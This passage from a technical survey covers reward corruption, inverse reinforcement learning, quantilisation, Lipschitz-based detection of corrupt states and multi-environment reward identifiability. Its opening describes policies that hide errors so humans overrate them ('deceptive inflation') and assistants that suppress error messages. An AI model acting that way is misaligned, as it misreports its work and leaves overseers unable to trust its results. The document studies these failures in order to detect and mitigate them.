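| Try, and show any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The learner picks the last policy. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy looks better than the truly optimal one and the human overestimates its value by more. They also define *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up true reward to keep the human from underestimating its value. For example, an assistant might print long logs that the human does not want to read, to prove that an installation worked.

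*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines a policy's *evaluation error* as its apparent reward minus its true reward, which equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Suppose that what the human sees depends only on the state, and that the learner's best policy differs from the truly best policy. The learner's policy then has more apparent reward and less true reward, so its evaluation error is larger. It must therefore involve more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

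Modeling what the human believes solves this problem in some cases. But Lang and colleagues prove that several rewards can still fit the comparisons equally well, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the human's beliefs. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the human thinks both cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of their values. If that average is 5, the learner could assign 5 to both cases, or 9 to success with suppression and 1 to success without it. The second assignment would give it a reason to suppress errors.

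Learning with the correct belief model found the best policy in three of four small tests with simulated humans, while ordinary learning found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. The harder problem is getting a belief model, because people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore models which features a person thinks about and what they believe about those features.

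The robot can also affect what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an action that leaves the human with less information about the state than another available action would. Even an assistant without bad intent may interfere, because it sometimes has to choose between informing the human and completing the task.

### Letting an advisor choose

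A learner that cannot tell which states are corrupt may still be able to avoid them. In Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can hand over any decision to an advisor who knows the environment and the reward. It acts alone when some action has a low enough expected loss and delegates otherwise.

This would solve the example with two buttons, provided that the robot starts in s₁. The advisor chooses among the robot's own actions, including the one that leads from s₁ to s₂, and will stay in s₁ or go to s₂ depending on which state they prefer. The robot therefore gets evidence about s₂ while it is in s₁, where it sees the human correctly.

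The advisor may make mistakes. Suppose one action leads to a permanent trap, a second wastes a step and a third earns a reward of 1. Wasting one step loses very little reward over a long horizon, so an advisor who chooses roughly in proportion to the stakes wastes almost half of the steps. The agent notices which action the advisor takes most often and then takes it every time, so it does almost twice as well as the advisor. Over a horizon of t steps, the agent delegates on the order of t^(2/3) steps to the advisor, or 10,000 in a million if we ignore constants.

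Everitt asked whether such an advisor would sometimes fall into the trap. Kosoy replied that it would, but the probability shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, because the theorem requires the advisor to become more careful as there is more to lose. The theorem also allows for events that corrupt the advisor, such as sabotage of the communication channel, but the advisor must avoid them as if the agent would behave in the worst possible way afterwards. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong.

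Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, relaxes the demands on the advisor's skill but lets the agent observe the reward directly. In corrupt states, both the reward and the advisor may be unreliable. The guarantee requires that:

- the agent starts in an uncorrupted state;
- from uncorrupted states, nothing the advisor might do leads to a corrupt one;
- the advisor never takes an action that causes a lasting loss, and takes a nearly optimal one with at least some fixed probability;
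- some nearly optimal action is always certain to avoid corruption.

The agent then treats every corrupt state as a dead end with no reward, so it has no reason to go there. Its average regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. Lengthening the horizon 10,000-fold therefore reduces this bound only tenfold.

Kosoy acknowledges that these conditions are unrealistic for people because they assume an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. The conditions also exclude the hardest cases above. A human who cannot see what is under the rug may unknowingly lead the robot into a corrupt state, and a random power cut may put the robot in one whatever the advisor does.

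### Choosing at random among good states

In *quantilisation*, which Everitt and colleagues take from Taylor, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The agent needs neither an advisor nor a second source of evidence.

Suppose at most q states are corrupt and the list contains N states. The chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/N, and any other state on the list has a true reward of at least δ. The average regret is therefore at most

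1 − δ · (1 − q/N).

A higher δ means better states but a shorter list, on which corrupt states make up a larger share. If good states are common, in the sense assumed earlier, the list contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of all |S| states. The best threshold is then δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a regret of at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

| Share of states that may be corrupt | Best threshold δ | Limit on average regret |
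|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The last row describes the flat with ten rooms and two faulty sensors, where an agent that treated reward as evidence could lose 0.9 per step.

Choosing at random helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones an optimising agent prefers. If corrupt states were scattered at random, it would achieve nothing. The agent must also choose randomly among states rather than actions. If a hundred actions lead to the corrupt state and one leads to a good state, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt one.

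Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column gives the average true reward expected from picking uniformly at random among the goal tiles, worth 0.9 each, and the corrupt tile, worth 0.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
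| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, quantilisation did about as well as a fair draw and far better than Q-learning. With one goal tile, all three thresholds put the same two tiles on the list and should have given similar results, but with the higher thresholds the agent chose the corrupt tile much more than half the time. Individual runs also varied widely around the averages, because an agent that draws the corrupt tile stays on it for the rest of the run.

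In most real tasks, an agent cannot collect reward by standing still, so it has to choose among policies. Choosing at random among all high-scoring policies would be unsafe, because many of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a version that groups policies by the states that supply their reward, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. They expect the idea to work well in the boat race, where going in circles scored only about 20 percent more than winning. An agent that accepted a 20 percent lower score could choose among many winning routes.

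Quantilisation applies whatever caused the corruption, including when the human is irrational or misinformed, but it depends on corrupt states being rare. In the two-button example, half the states are corrupt, and an agent that chooses between them at random still loses 0.5 per step on average. Hidden failures may not be rare either if an assistant can suppress the error message from any task it attempts.

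## Finding corrupt states by comparing neighbouring states

Quantilisation limits the harm from corrupt states but does not identify them. An agent can sometimes identify a corrupt state without outside evidence about it, if the agent knows that the true reward changes only gradually between neighbouring states. A reading of 11 surrounded by readings of 6 and 7 is then probably false. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm and proved that it finds every corrupt state under certain conditions.

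### The smoothness assumption

The method needs a distance d(x, y) between any two states. The distance must be a *metric*, meaning that it is zero only between a state and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a route through a third state. On a grid, Mancuso and colleagues use the Manhattan distance, which is the number of horizontal and vertical moves between two cells. They assume that for every pair of states the true reward R satisfies

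|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

This is a *Lipschitz condition*. The true rewards of adjacent cells may differ by at most 1, those of cells two moves apart by at most 2, and so on. If the observed rewards C(x) and C(y) differ by more than the limit, at least one must be false.

A single violation does not show which reading is false, so the method compares each state with many others. Mancuso and colleagues offer two measures of how badly a state x conflicts with a set of states A. The *number of Lipschitz violations* counts the states y in A for which |C(x) − C(y)| > d(x, y). The *total Lipschitz violation* adds up the excesses:

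TLV(x) = Σ max{0, |C(x) − C(y)| − d(x, y)},

where the sum runs over all y in A. The paper prints min instead of max, which must be a mistake. With min, every violation would contribute zero and the pairs that satisfy the condition would contribute negative amounts. But the paper describes the measure as the summed size of the violations and requires that it never be negative.

A smooth true reward is not enough for detection, because the mirror image in the no-free-lunch proof is just as smooth as the original. Mancuso and colleagues therefore also assume that the corruption is *spiky*, meaning that every corrupt state conflicts more with the sound states alone than any sound state does with all states together.

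Sound states never conflict with each other, so if there are q corrupt states, a sound state can have at most q violations. The corruption is therefore spiky by the first measure whenever each corrupt state conflicts with more than q sound ones. The majority vote among witnesses needed a similar margin. The method cannot help in the two-button example, because a conflict between two states counts equally against both.

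### The algorithm on part of a grid

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the violation measure of every state against all the others.
2. Sort the states from the largest measure to the smallest.
3. Take the next state on the list and recompute its measure, leaving out the states already flagged.
4. If the result is above zero, flag the state as corrupt and return to step 3. If it is zero, stop.

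If the corruption is spiky, all the corrupt states come first on the list. Each still conflicts with sound states when the algorithm reaches it, so the algorithm flags it. When the algorithm reaches the first sound state, only sound states remain, and they have no violations, so it stops.

Mancuso and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid called Corners. The agent starts in the bottom right corner, and the goal in the top left is worth 10. Every other cell is worth 10 minus its distance from the goal in rows or columns, whichever is larger. The other two corners are worth 6, but the agent observes 11 there. These are the observed rewards in six cells at the top right:

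| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 (true reward 6) |
| Row 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The corner compares with the other five cells as follows:

| Compared with | Difference in reward | Distance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 1, column 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 2, column 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 2, column 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 2, column 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

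The corner has four violations and a total violation of 10. No other cell has more than one violation or a total above 4, so the algorithm flags the corner first. The cell below the corner is next when cells are ranked by total violation. Its only conflict was with the corner, so its measure is now zero and the algorithm stops. On the full grid, each false corner has eight violations and a total of 17, while no sound cell has more than two violations or a total above 4.

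The neighbours also limit the corner's true reward. It must be at least 6, because a cell worth 7 is one move away, and at most 7, because a cell worth 6 is one move away. Mancuso and colleagues suggest using such bounds to decide which true rewards to ask a supervisor about when each question is expensive.

For training, the agent replaces the reward of each flagged state with a lower bound on the state's true reward, so the agent has no false incentive to visit a corrupt state. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the agent then learns a policy that is optimal under the true reward, provided that at least one such policy avoids all corrupt states.

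### Results on two grids

An agent that is still learning does not have a complete map, so in the experiments the algorithm ran on the states in each batch of experience. The guarantee then depends on a much stronger assumption, that the corruption is spiky within every path the agent might take. The second grid, OnTheWay, has two more cells with a false reading of 11, and the best route to the goal has to cross one of them. All agents used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

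| Grid | Training reward | Observed reward earned | True reward earned | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Observed | 73 | 48 | 5,421 |
| Corners | True | 64 | 64 | 31,410 |
| Corners | Observed, with detection | 64 | 64 | 57,000 |
| OnTheWay | Observed | 73 | 48 | 4,194 |
| OnTheWay | True | 64 | 64 | 45,310 |
| OnTheWay | Observed, with detection | 64 | 64 | 94,380 |

These scores are consistent with episodes of eight steps. An agent that goes straight to a false corner and stays there observes a reward of 6 three times and 11 five times, for a total of 73, but its true reward is 8 × 6 = 48. The best route zigzags along the diagonal to the goal and earns 6 + 7 + 7 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 9 + 10 = 64.

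The algorithm has to count each cell once, however often the agent visits it. Otherwise, if the agent stayed in the corner, its five readings of 11 there would outnumber its readings of 6 on the way, and the algorithm would flag the uncorrupted cells first. The algorithm never removes a flag, so an early mistake is permanent.

OnTheWay breaks the condition that some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, and Mancuso and colleagues take the agent's success there as a sign that they could weaken the condition. But the grid is easier than this suggests, because each corrupt cell on the route lies between a cell worth 9 and a cell worth 7. Its true reward must therefore be exactly 8, which is also the lower bound. (The paper's diagram gives these cells a true reward of 6, but no eight-step route could then earn 64.) A grid with a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on each corrupt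 cell's reward would be a harder test.

With detection, the agent needed 1.8 times as many episodes on Corners as the agent given the true reward, and 2.1 times as many on OnTheWay. Mancuso and colleagues suspect this is because good and mediocre policies differ less in return under the replacement rewards. That seems unlikely, because in both grids the lower bound equals the true reward in every corrupt cell once the agent knows the surrounding cells. They also warn that these episode counts are noisy. When they ran detection on uncorrupted rewards, the agent needed only 3 percent more episodes on Corners and 14 percent more on OnTheWay.

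### Errors to expect

The researchers designed both grids with a smooth true reward and sharp corruption. But in many real tasks, the true reward also changes sharply between neighbouring states. If a goal is worth 10 and every other cell is worth 0, the algorithm flags the goal as corrupt and replaces its reward with −1, the lower bound set by the cells next to it. The agent would then learn to avoid the goal.

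Gradual corruption causes the opposite error. If the false corner read 7 instead of 11, it would not conflict with any cell. Small errors can also add up over a distance. Suppose the true rewards in a corridor of ten rooms fall from 10 to 1, while the readings rise from 1 to 10. All ten readings are false, but the readings in neighbouring rooms differ by only 1, so the algorithm flags nothing and the agent walks to the worst room.

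A cluster of corrupt states can make the algorithm flag the sound states instead. Suppose five rooms in a row have readings of 6, 6, 20, 20 and 20, and the last three share a broken camera. Each sound room conflicts with three others, and each corrupt room with only two, so the algorithm flags the two sound rooms and then stops because the remaining three agree.

The designers must also choose the distance measure in advance, and its scale can change the result. Jenner and Gleave's *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses a grid where the goal in one corner is worth 1 and every other cell is worth 0. The goal passes the test if each move counts as a distance of 1, but if each move counts as 0.5, the goal conflicts with both adjacent cells and the algorithm flags it.

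Counting the moves between states can also be a misleading measure of distance, since standing at the top of a staircase is one careless step from falling, yet the two states have very different rewards. Mancuso and colleagues hope that future methods will learn the distance measure from experience. Such a method would have to avoid treating sharp changes in reward as normal just because they appear in corrupt readings.

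### When the rewards come from inverse reinforcement learning

Mancuso and colleagues mention inverse reinforcement learning as a possible source of corrupt rewards, but their experiments use only a reward signal. Nobody appears to have tested their algorithm on a table of inferred rewards, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results would carry over.

Inferred rewards often have an arbitrary scale. If the learner underestimates β fivefold, as in the two-room flat, rewards of 8 and 7 in neighbouring cells become 40 and 35, and the algorithm finds violations throughout the grid. If the inferred rewards are ten times too small, the algorithm finds no violations, even at the false corner, where a cell with a reward of 1.1 is next to one with a reward of 0.7.

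Many methods also build smoothness into the inference. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, describe an approach in which the prior makes the rewards of similar states similar. A typical choice gives the rewards of two states with features x and x′ a covariance of

σ² · exp(−(ξ/2) · ‖x − x′‖²),

where σ² sets the size of the rewards and ξ how quickly the similarity fades. With ξ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. False evidence about one state therefore also changes the inferred rewards of its neighbours.

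Suppose a learner crudely smooths the Corners grid by replacing each cell's reward with the average of its own reward and those of the cells next to it. The false corner falls from 11 to 8, which is still 2 too high, and the cells beside it rise to 8.25 and 7.5. The corner no longer conflicts with any cell. The remaining violations are all between cells whose original readings were correct, so the algorithm would flag only those cells.

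In adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and its output serves as the reward. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that an efficient version of this method learned well only when training penalised sharp changes in the reward. Because this penalty encourages smoothness, the resulting reward may pass a smoothness test even if it is incorrect.

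*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) reports results for a simulated four-legged robot with altered body mass. Policies trained on a reward learned with a smoothness penalty scored 1,194 on average, compared with 581 without the penalty and 3,168 for the expert. Results varied widely between runs, but the smoother reward was clearly still far from adequate.

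It may be better to look for outliers in the evidence before any smoothing. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) do this for people's choices between pairs of responses in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. Their method fits a reward while allowing a few choices to be wrong, with a penalty that keeps the number of exceptions small. They prove that it identifies the wrong choices and recovers the reward if the number of wrong choices grows more slowly than the data, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. The jammed location sensor would not meet this condition, because it falsified the same share of every demonstration.

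Inference can also create jumps between neighbouring states that are absent from the true reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues ran a standard maximum entropy method on demonstrations from three groups of experts, who took different paths across a grid to the same goal. The inferred reward overfitted the demonstrated paths, even though the true reward was sparse. But the true reward can also be high along a path. Jenner and Gleave built a grid whose true reward favours one diagonal path, and a neighbour test cannot distinguish that reward from an overfitted one.

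Potential shaping can add jumps in reward between neighbouring states without changing the optimal policies. Jenner and Gleave therefore search among equivalent rewards for the sparsest or smoothest one before anyone inspects it. In their gridworlds, this recovered something close to the original reward after they had disguised it, but a reward inferred by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning remained far from the true one even after the same search. Simplifying a reward before comparing neighbouring states would remove some false alarms, though choosing the smoothest equivalent could also hide a real spike.

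### Paraphrases as neighbours

Researchers have tested a similar idea on the reward models used with language models. A *reward model* is a network that scores responses, usually after training on human preferences. Two responses with the same meaning should get about the same score, so paraphrases serve as neighbouring states. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed prompts and responses in 28 ways, including paraphrasing them, adding typing errors and changing their format. They then checked whether ten leading reward models still preferred the better of two responses.

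The models often failed, in many cases doing worse than chance. One test showed that a model relied partly on the format of the answers. In the original mathematics questions, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong answer always under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced the model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On a set of difficult chat questions, this reduced the drop in accuracy on altered questions from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, and it also helped with changes the model had not seen in training. But part of this reduction came from accuracy on the original questions falling from 70.6 to 66.4 percent, while accuracy on the altered ones rose from 54.1 to 57.7 percent. This test also would not detect when a model gives two paraphrases the same wrong score.

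## Observing the same demonstrator under different transition dynamics

Unlike comparing neighbouring states, comparing environments does not require the true reward to change gradually. If the owner drives the robot in one flat and then in another where the doors behave differently, one reward should explain both logs. If no reward does, either some of the evidence is false or the learner has assumed something false about the owner.

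### Why one environment is not enough

Take a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model with weight λ on entropy. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, and V(s) the value of state s, including the bonus for randomness. The model implies

λ · log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − V(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Rearranging gives a formula for the reward:

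r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

With a long enough log, we can learn the action probabilities π and the transition dynamics T, but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function V, exactly one reward gives the demonstrator those values and the observed behaviour. We can see why by substituting the formula's reward into the action values, which gives Q(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + V(s). In this model the value of a state is λ · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), which equals V(s) because the action probabilities add up to one.

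Counting parameters gives the same answer. With S states and A actions, a reward has S · A numbers. The policy provides only S(A − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves S numbers in the reward undetermined, one value per state.

In the two-room flat with λ = 1, the owner makes the right choice 71 percent of the time. These three rewards all predict exactly that:

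| Assumed value of kitchen, bathroom | Kitchen, stay | Kitchen, move | Bathroom, stay | Bathroom, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.41, 12.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −1.24 | −0.34 |
| 0, 10 | −0.34 | −10.24 | −0.24 | 9.66 |

The first row is the true reward. In the second, the owner considers only the current step, which Cao and colleagues say many methods tacitly assume. In the third, the owner gains 9.66 by leaving the bathroom and loses 10.24 by leaving the kitchen.

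The rows differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the states. Each step cancels what the previous step added for arriving in the current state, so over a whole path only −Φ(starting state) remains. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, and the demonstrator has no reason to behave differently. Ng and others described this in 1999. Cao and colleagues proved that, for an entropy-regularised demonstrator in one environment, the only rewards that fit are those that differ from each other in this way, averaged over next states.

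Extra knowledge about the reward can remove the ambiguity. Only the first row gives both actions in a room the same reward, so if rewards are known to depend only on the room, a learner could recover the reward from one flat, up to a constant. But that assumption would be wrong for an owner who minds the noise of the door.

### The two-environment theorem as a test

Now let the same demonstrator, with the same reward, act in a second environment with different transition dynamics. (A different discount factor can also work.) The formula must give the same reward in both, so for every state and action

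λ · log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ · Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) · V₁(s′) = λ · log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ · Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) · V₂(s′).

These are S · A linear equations in 2S unknowns, the values of the states in each environment. They cannot determine all the unknowns, because adding a constant to the reward shifts every value without changing behaviour. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations leave only this constant undetermined. They prove that either no reward is then consistent with both policies, or exactly one is, up to a constant.

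Cao and colleagues are interested in the unique reward and do not develop the other case, but it can serve as a test. With 2S − 1 unknowns that matter, the number of equations left over as consistency conditions is

S · A − (2S − 1) = S(A − 2) + 1.

Counting free parameters confirms this. Two arbitrary policies have 2S(A − 1) free parameters, while a reward, ignoring the constant, has only S · A − 1. The difference is again S(A − 2) + 1, which gives one condition with two actions, however many states there are, and S + 1 conditions with three. A third environment adds another S(A − 1) conditions, because a learner that already has the reward can predict the whole policy there.

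With enough conditions, the learner may also be able to find the faulty state. False evidence in a single state affects only that state's A equations, so the learner can leave out each state in turn and see when the remaining equations agree. With ten states and three actions, there are 11 conditions, and at least eight remain after the learner removes a state.

### One misread room

"Move" always works in the first flat, but in the second the door sticks and it works half the time. The owner still wants the robot in the kitchen but has a little less to gain from pressing the right button, so presses it 69 percent of the time instead of 71.

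Two states and two actions leave one condition. To find it, let Lᵢ be the logarithm of the odds of "move" against "stay" in flat i, and xᵢ how much more the kitchen is worth than the bathroom there. Subtracting each room's equation for "stay" from its equation for "move" gives

L₁(kitchen) + 0.9 · x₁ = L₂(kitchen) + 0.45 · x₂,

L₁(bathroom) − 0.9 · x₁ = L₂(bathroom) − 0.45 · x₂.

Adding the two removes both unknowns:

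L₁(kitchen) + L₁(bathroom) = L₂(kitchen) + L₂(bathroom).

Each side is the extra reward for pressing "move" instead of "stay", added up over the two rooms. If the evidence is sound, the left side is −0.90 + 0.90 and the right side is −0.82 + 0.82, so both are zero.

Now suppose that steam in the bathroom makes the robot mistake each button on the remote control for the other and carry out the wrong command. The logged actions still match the robot's movements, so the transitions look normal. If the owner doesn't notice and presses the buttons as before, the left side becomes −0.90 − 0.90 = −1.80 and the right side −0.82 − 0.82 = −1.64. The first log implies an average reward of −0.90 for moving and the second implies −0.82, so no reward fits both.

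Either log on its own would have passed any test of fit, since it matches an owner who likes both rooms equally and dislikes moving. The condition does not show which room's reward is wrong, and an alarm need not mean corruption. Suppose the owner dislikes going through the door, and each passage lowers the reward by 1. Pressing "move" then lowers the expected reward by 1 in the first flat but by only 0.5 in the second. In this case the learner's mistake was to assume that the reward depends on the action but not on where it leads. A wrong model of the owner's behaviour could also raise the alarm.

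### How different the environments must be

The definition of value-distinguishing environments is awkward to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that a computer can verify directly. It uses a matrix with one block row for each action a, made of I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1.

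They checked the condition on 100 sets of random dynamics with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. It also held on a grid of 100 cells where a random move replaced the chosen one 20 percent of the time in one environment and 40 percent in the other. The formula above gives 55 consistency conditions for the random dynamics and 201 for the grid.

Some environments never meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes by itself, like the weather or the power cuts in the flat, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward. The learner may still know enough to act well. A reward learned in two environments is guaranteed to give the right policy in a third if a demonstration in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward, which can be checked with another rank condition. On a grid with changing wind, four demonstrators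 under different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

When the learner has only estimated the dynamics, a tiny error can change the matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value. For the flat with the sticking door, the margin requires the learner to know how often the door works to within about one percentage point. This is stricter than necessary, since any failure rate above zero would be enough.

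The policies are estimates as well, which causes a more serious problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, whose rewards are 1 and 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state slightly changes the transition probabilities. The rank condition holds no matter how small this change is, but the true reward with its sign reversed still fits the first environment perfectly and the second almost perfectly. A learner with finite data could easily choose this reversed reward.

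They therefore measure how different the environments are by an angle. The rewards that potential shaping can add in one environment form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and each environment has its own surface. All the surfaces share one line, the constant rewards, so the first angle between any two is zero. The *second principal angle* θ₂ shows how far they diverge otherwise. Suppose both demonstrators come within ε̂ of the best possible result under the inferred reward. Then a robot that uses this reward in any other environment loses at most

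ε̂ / [η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the limit four times as high.

The same angle indicates how hard the misread room is to detect. The last column of this table gives the number of choices the learner must record in each room of each flat before the mismatch reaches two standard errors.

| How often "move" works in the second flat | θ₂ | Cost of moving, first log | Cost of moving, second log | Choices needed |
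|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3° | 0.90 | 0.89 | about 200,000 |
| 50% | 2.7° | 0.90 | 0.82 | about 2,900 |
| Never | 42° | 0.90 | 0 | 22 |

The locked door is by far the best choice, even though a log from that flat alone can't be used to infer which room the owner prefers. "Move" and "stay" have the same effect there, so any preference between them reflects how the owner feels about pressing the button itself.

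Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee is much weaker than the table suggests. For the usual entropy bonus, the limit contains the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/λ), where H = 1/(1 − γ) and R is the largest reward. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1, these two factors multiply to about two trillion. But this limit is for the worst case, and rewards transferred as expected in their experiments on a windy grid. They learned rewards from demonstrations under north and east winds, then tested them under a south wind and in still air with the actions reassigned. Stronger training winds made the angle larger, and the reward transferred better.

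### Choosing the environments

A learner that can choose the environments needs surprisingly few. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. If the learner can set the dynamics freely, it proceeds in two stages:

1. It pairs off the states and lets the demonstrator choose between the two in each pair. Only the winners go on to the next round, so the best state emerges after about log₂ S environments. The worst state emerges in the same way.
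2. For every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. It then adjusts the odds until the demonstrator is indifferent. All states can share the same series of environments.

For S = 100 states and a permitted error of ε = 0.01, this takes about 21 environments, and the number grows only with the logarithm of S/ε.

Few experimenters can choose environments freely. When the learner has to pick from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh recommend the one guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate reward functions. They tested this on ten-by-ten mazes in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. No method that used a single maze got the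 error below 5.

However, this approach provides no consistency test, because a constant reward fits any optimal demonstrator. If only constant rewards fit the demonstrations under all the dynamics, a learner could at most treat that as a warning.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (November 2026) gave the first method for choosing dynamics that has a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs to learn a transferable reward. The demonstrator is entropy-regularised, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice of environment. It then calculates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment depends on the least certain aspects of the reward, and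 requests the next demonstration where that dependence is strongest.

Villin and colleagues prove that the greatest loss in any available environment then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. In other environments, a further loss may remain if behaviour there depends on aspects of the reward that no available environment reveals.

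The experiments used random dynamics with 20 states and five actions. Each learner could choose among ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations. The table gives the greatest loss over 1,000 new environments.

| How the learner chose | Environments all about equally different | Some similar, some isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Actively from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Actively after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
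| An earlier active method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Using several environments mattered most when they were all about equally different, and in that case simply rotating through them did nearly as well as actively choosing among them. Active choice helped more when some environments were redundant. With 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed only 20 demonstrations to match rotation with 100 demonstrations. The theory requires the warm-up, but skipping it gave results at least as good.

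The active learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In open mazes of this kind, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same. The locked door in the flat is useful for a similar reason.

All the demonstrators in these tests were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly, with a known λ. The method looks for environments that reveal the reward, which may not be the ones most likely to expose a fault. It also returns the best-fitting reward even when the logs are inconsistent with each other, so testing for consistency requires a separate check of the remaining misfit.

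### Can a reward from one environment transfer?

The learner often has demonstrations from only one environment but has to act in a slightly different one. Skalse and Abate prove that success is not guaranteed, however small the change in dynamics. For all the standard behavioural models, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include some that rank policies in the second environment as differently as possible. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as actions make some difference.

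Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour seem to prove the opposite. In their theorem, a reward learned from one demonstrator transfers to similar enough environments with at most a small loss.

An example shows how both can be right. In the flat where "move" always works, potential shaping can turn the true reward into this one:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1,801 |
| Bathroom | −200 | −2,000 |

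An optimal robot still stays in the kitchen. Leaving earns 1,801 at once, but the bathroom is then worth −2,000, or −1,800 after discounting, so leaving is worth 1 in total and staying is worth 10. If the door fails once in a hundred attempts, the expected discounted loss from the bathroom falls from 1,800 to 1,782. Leaving is then worth about 19, so the robot goes to the bathroom and stays there.

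A one-percent change had this effect only because the rewards were in the thousands. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's limit grows with the square of the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner considers, so it is useful only if the learner knows that rewards are of moderate size. Skalse and Abate do not bound the size of rewards, and they allow the reward to depend on the next state. Their proof for changed dynamics does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action.

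With two sufficiently different environments, the learner can rule out the reward in the table without bounding the rewards, because that reward would predict the wrong behaviour in the flat with the sticking door.

### Faults that leave the logs consistent

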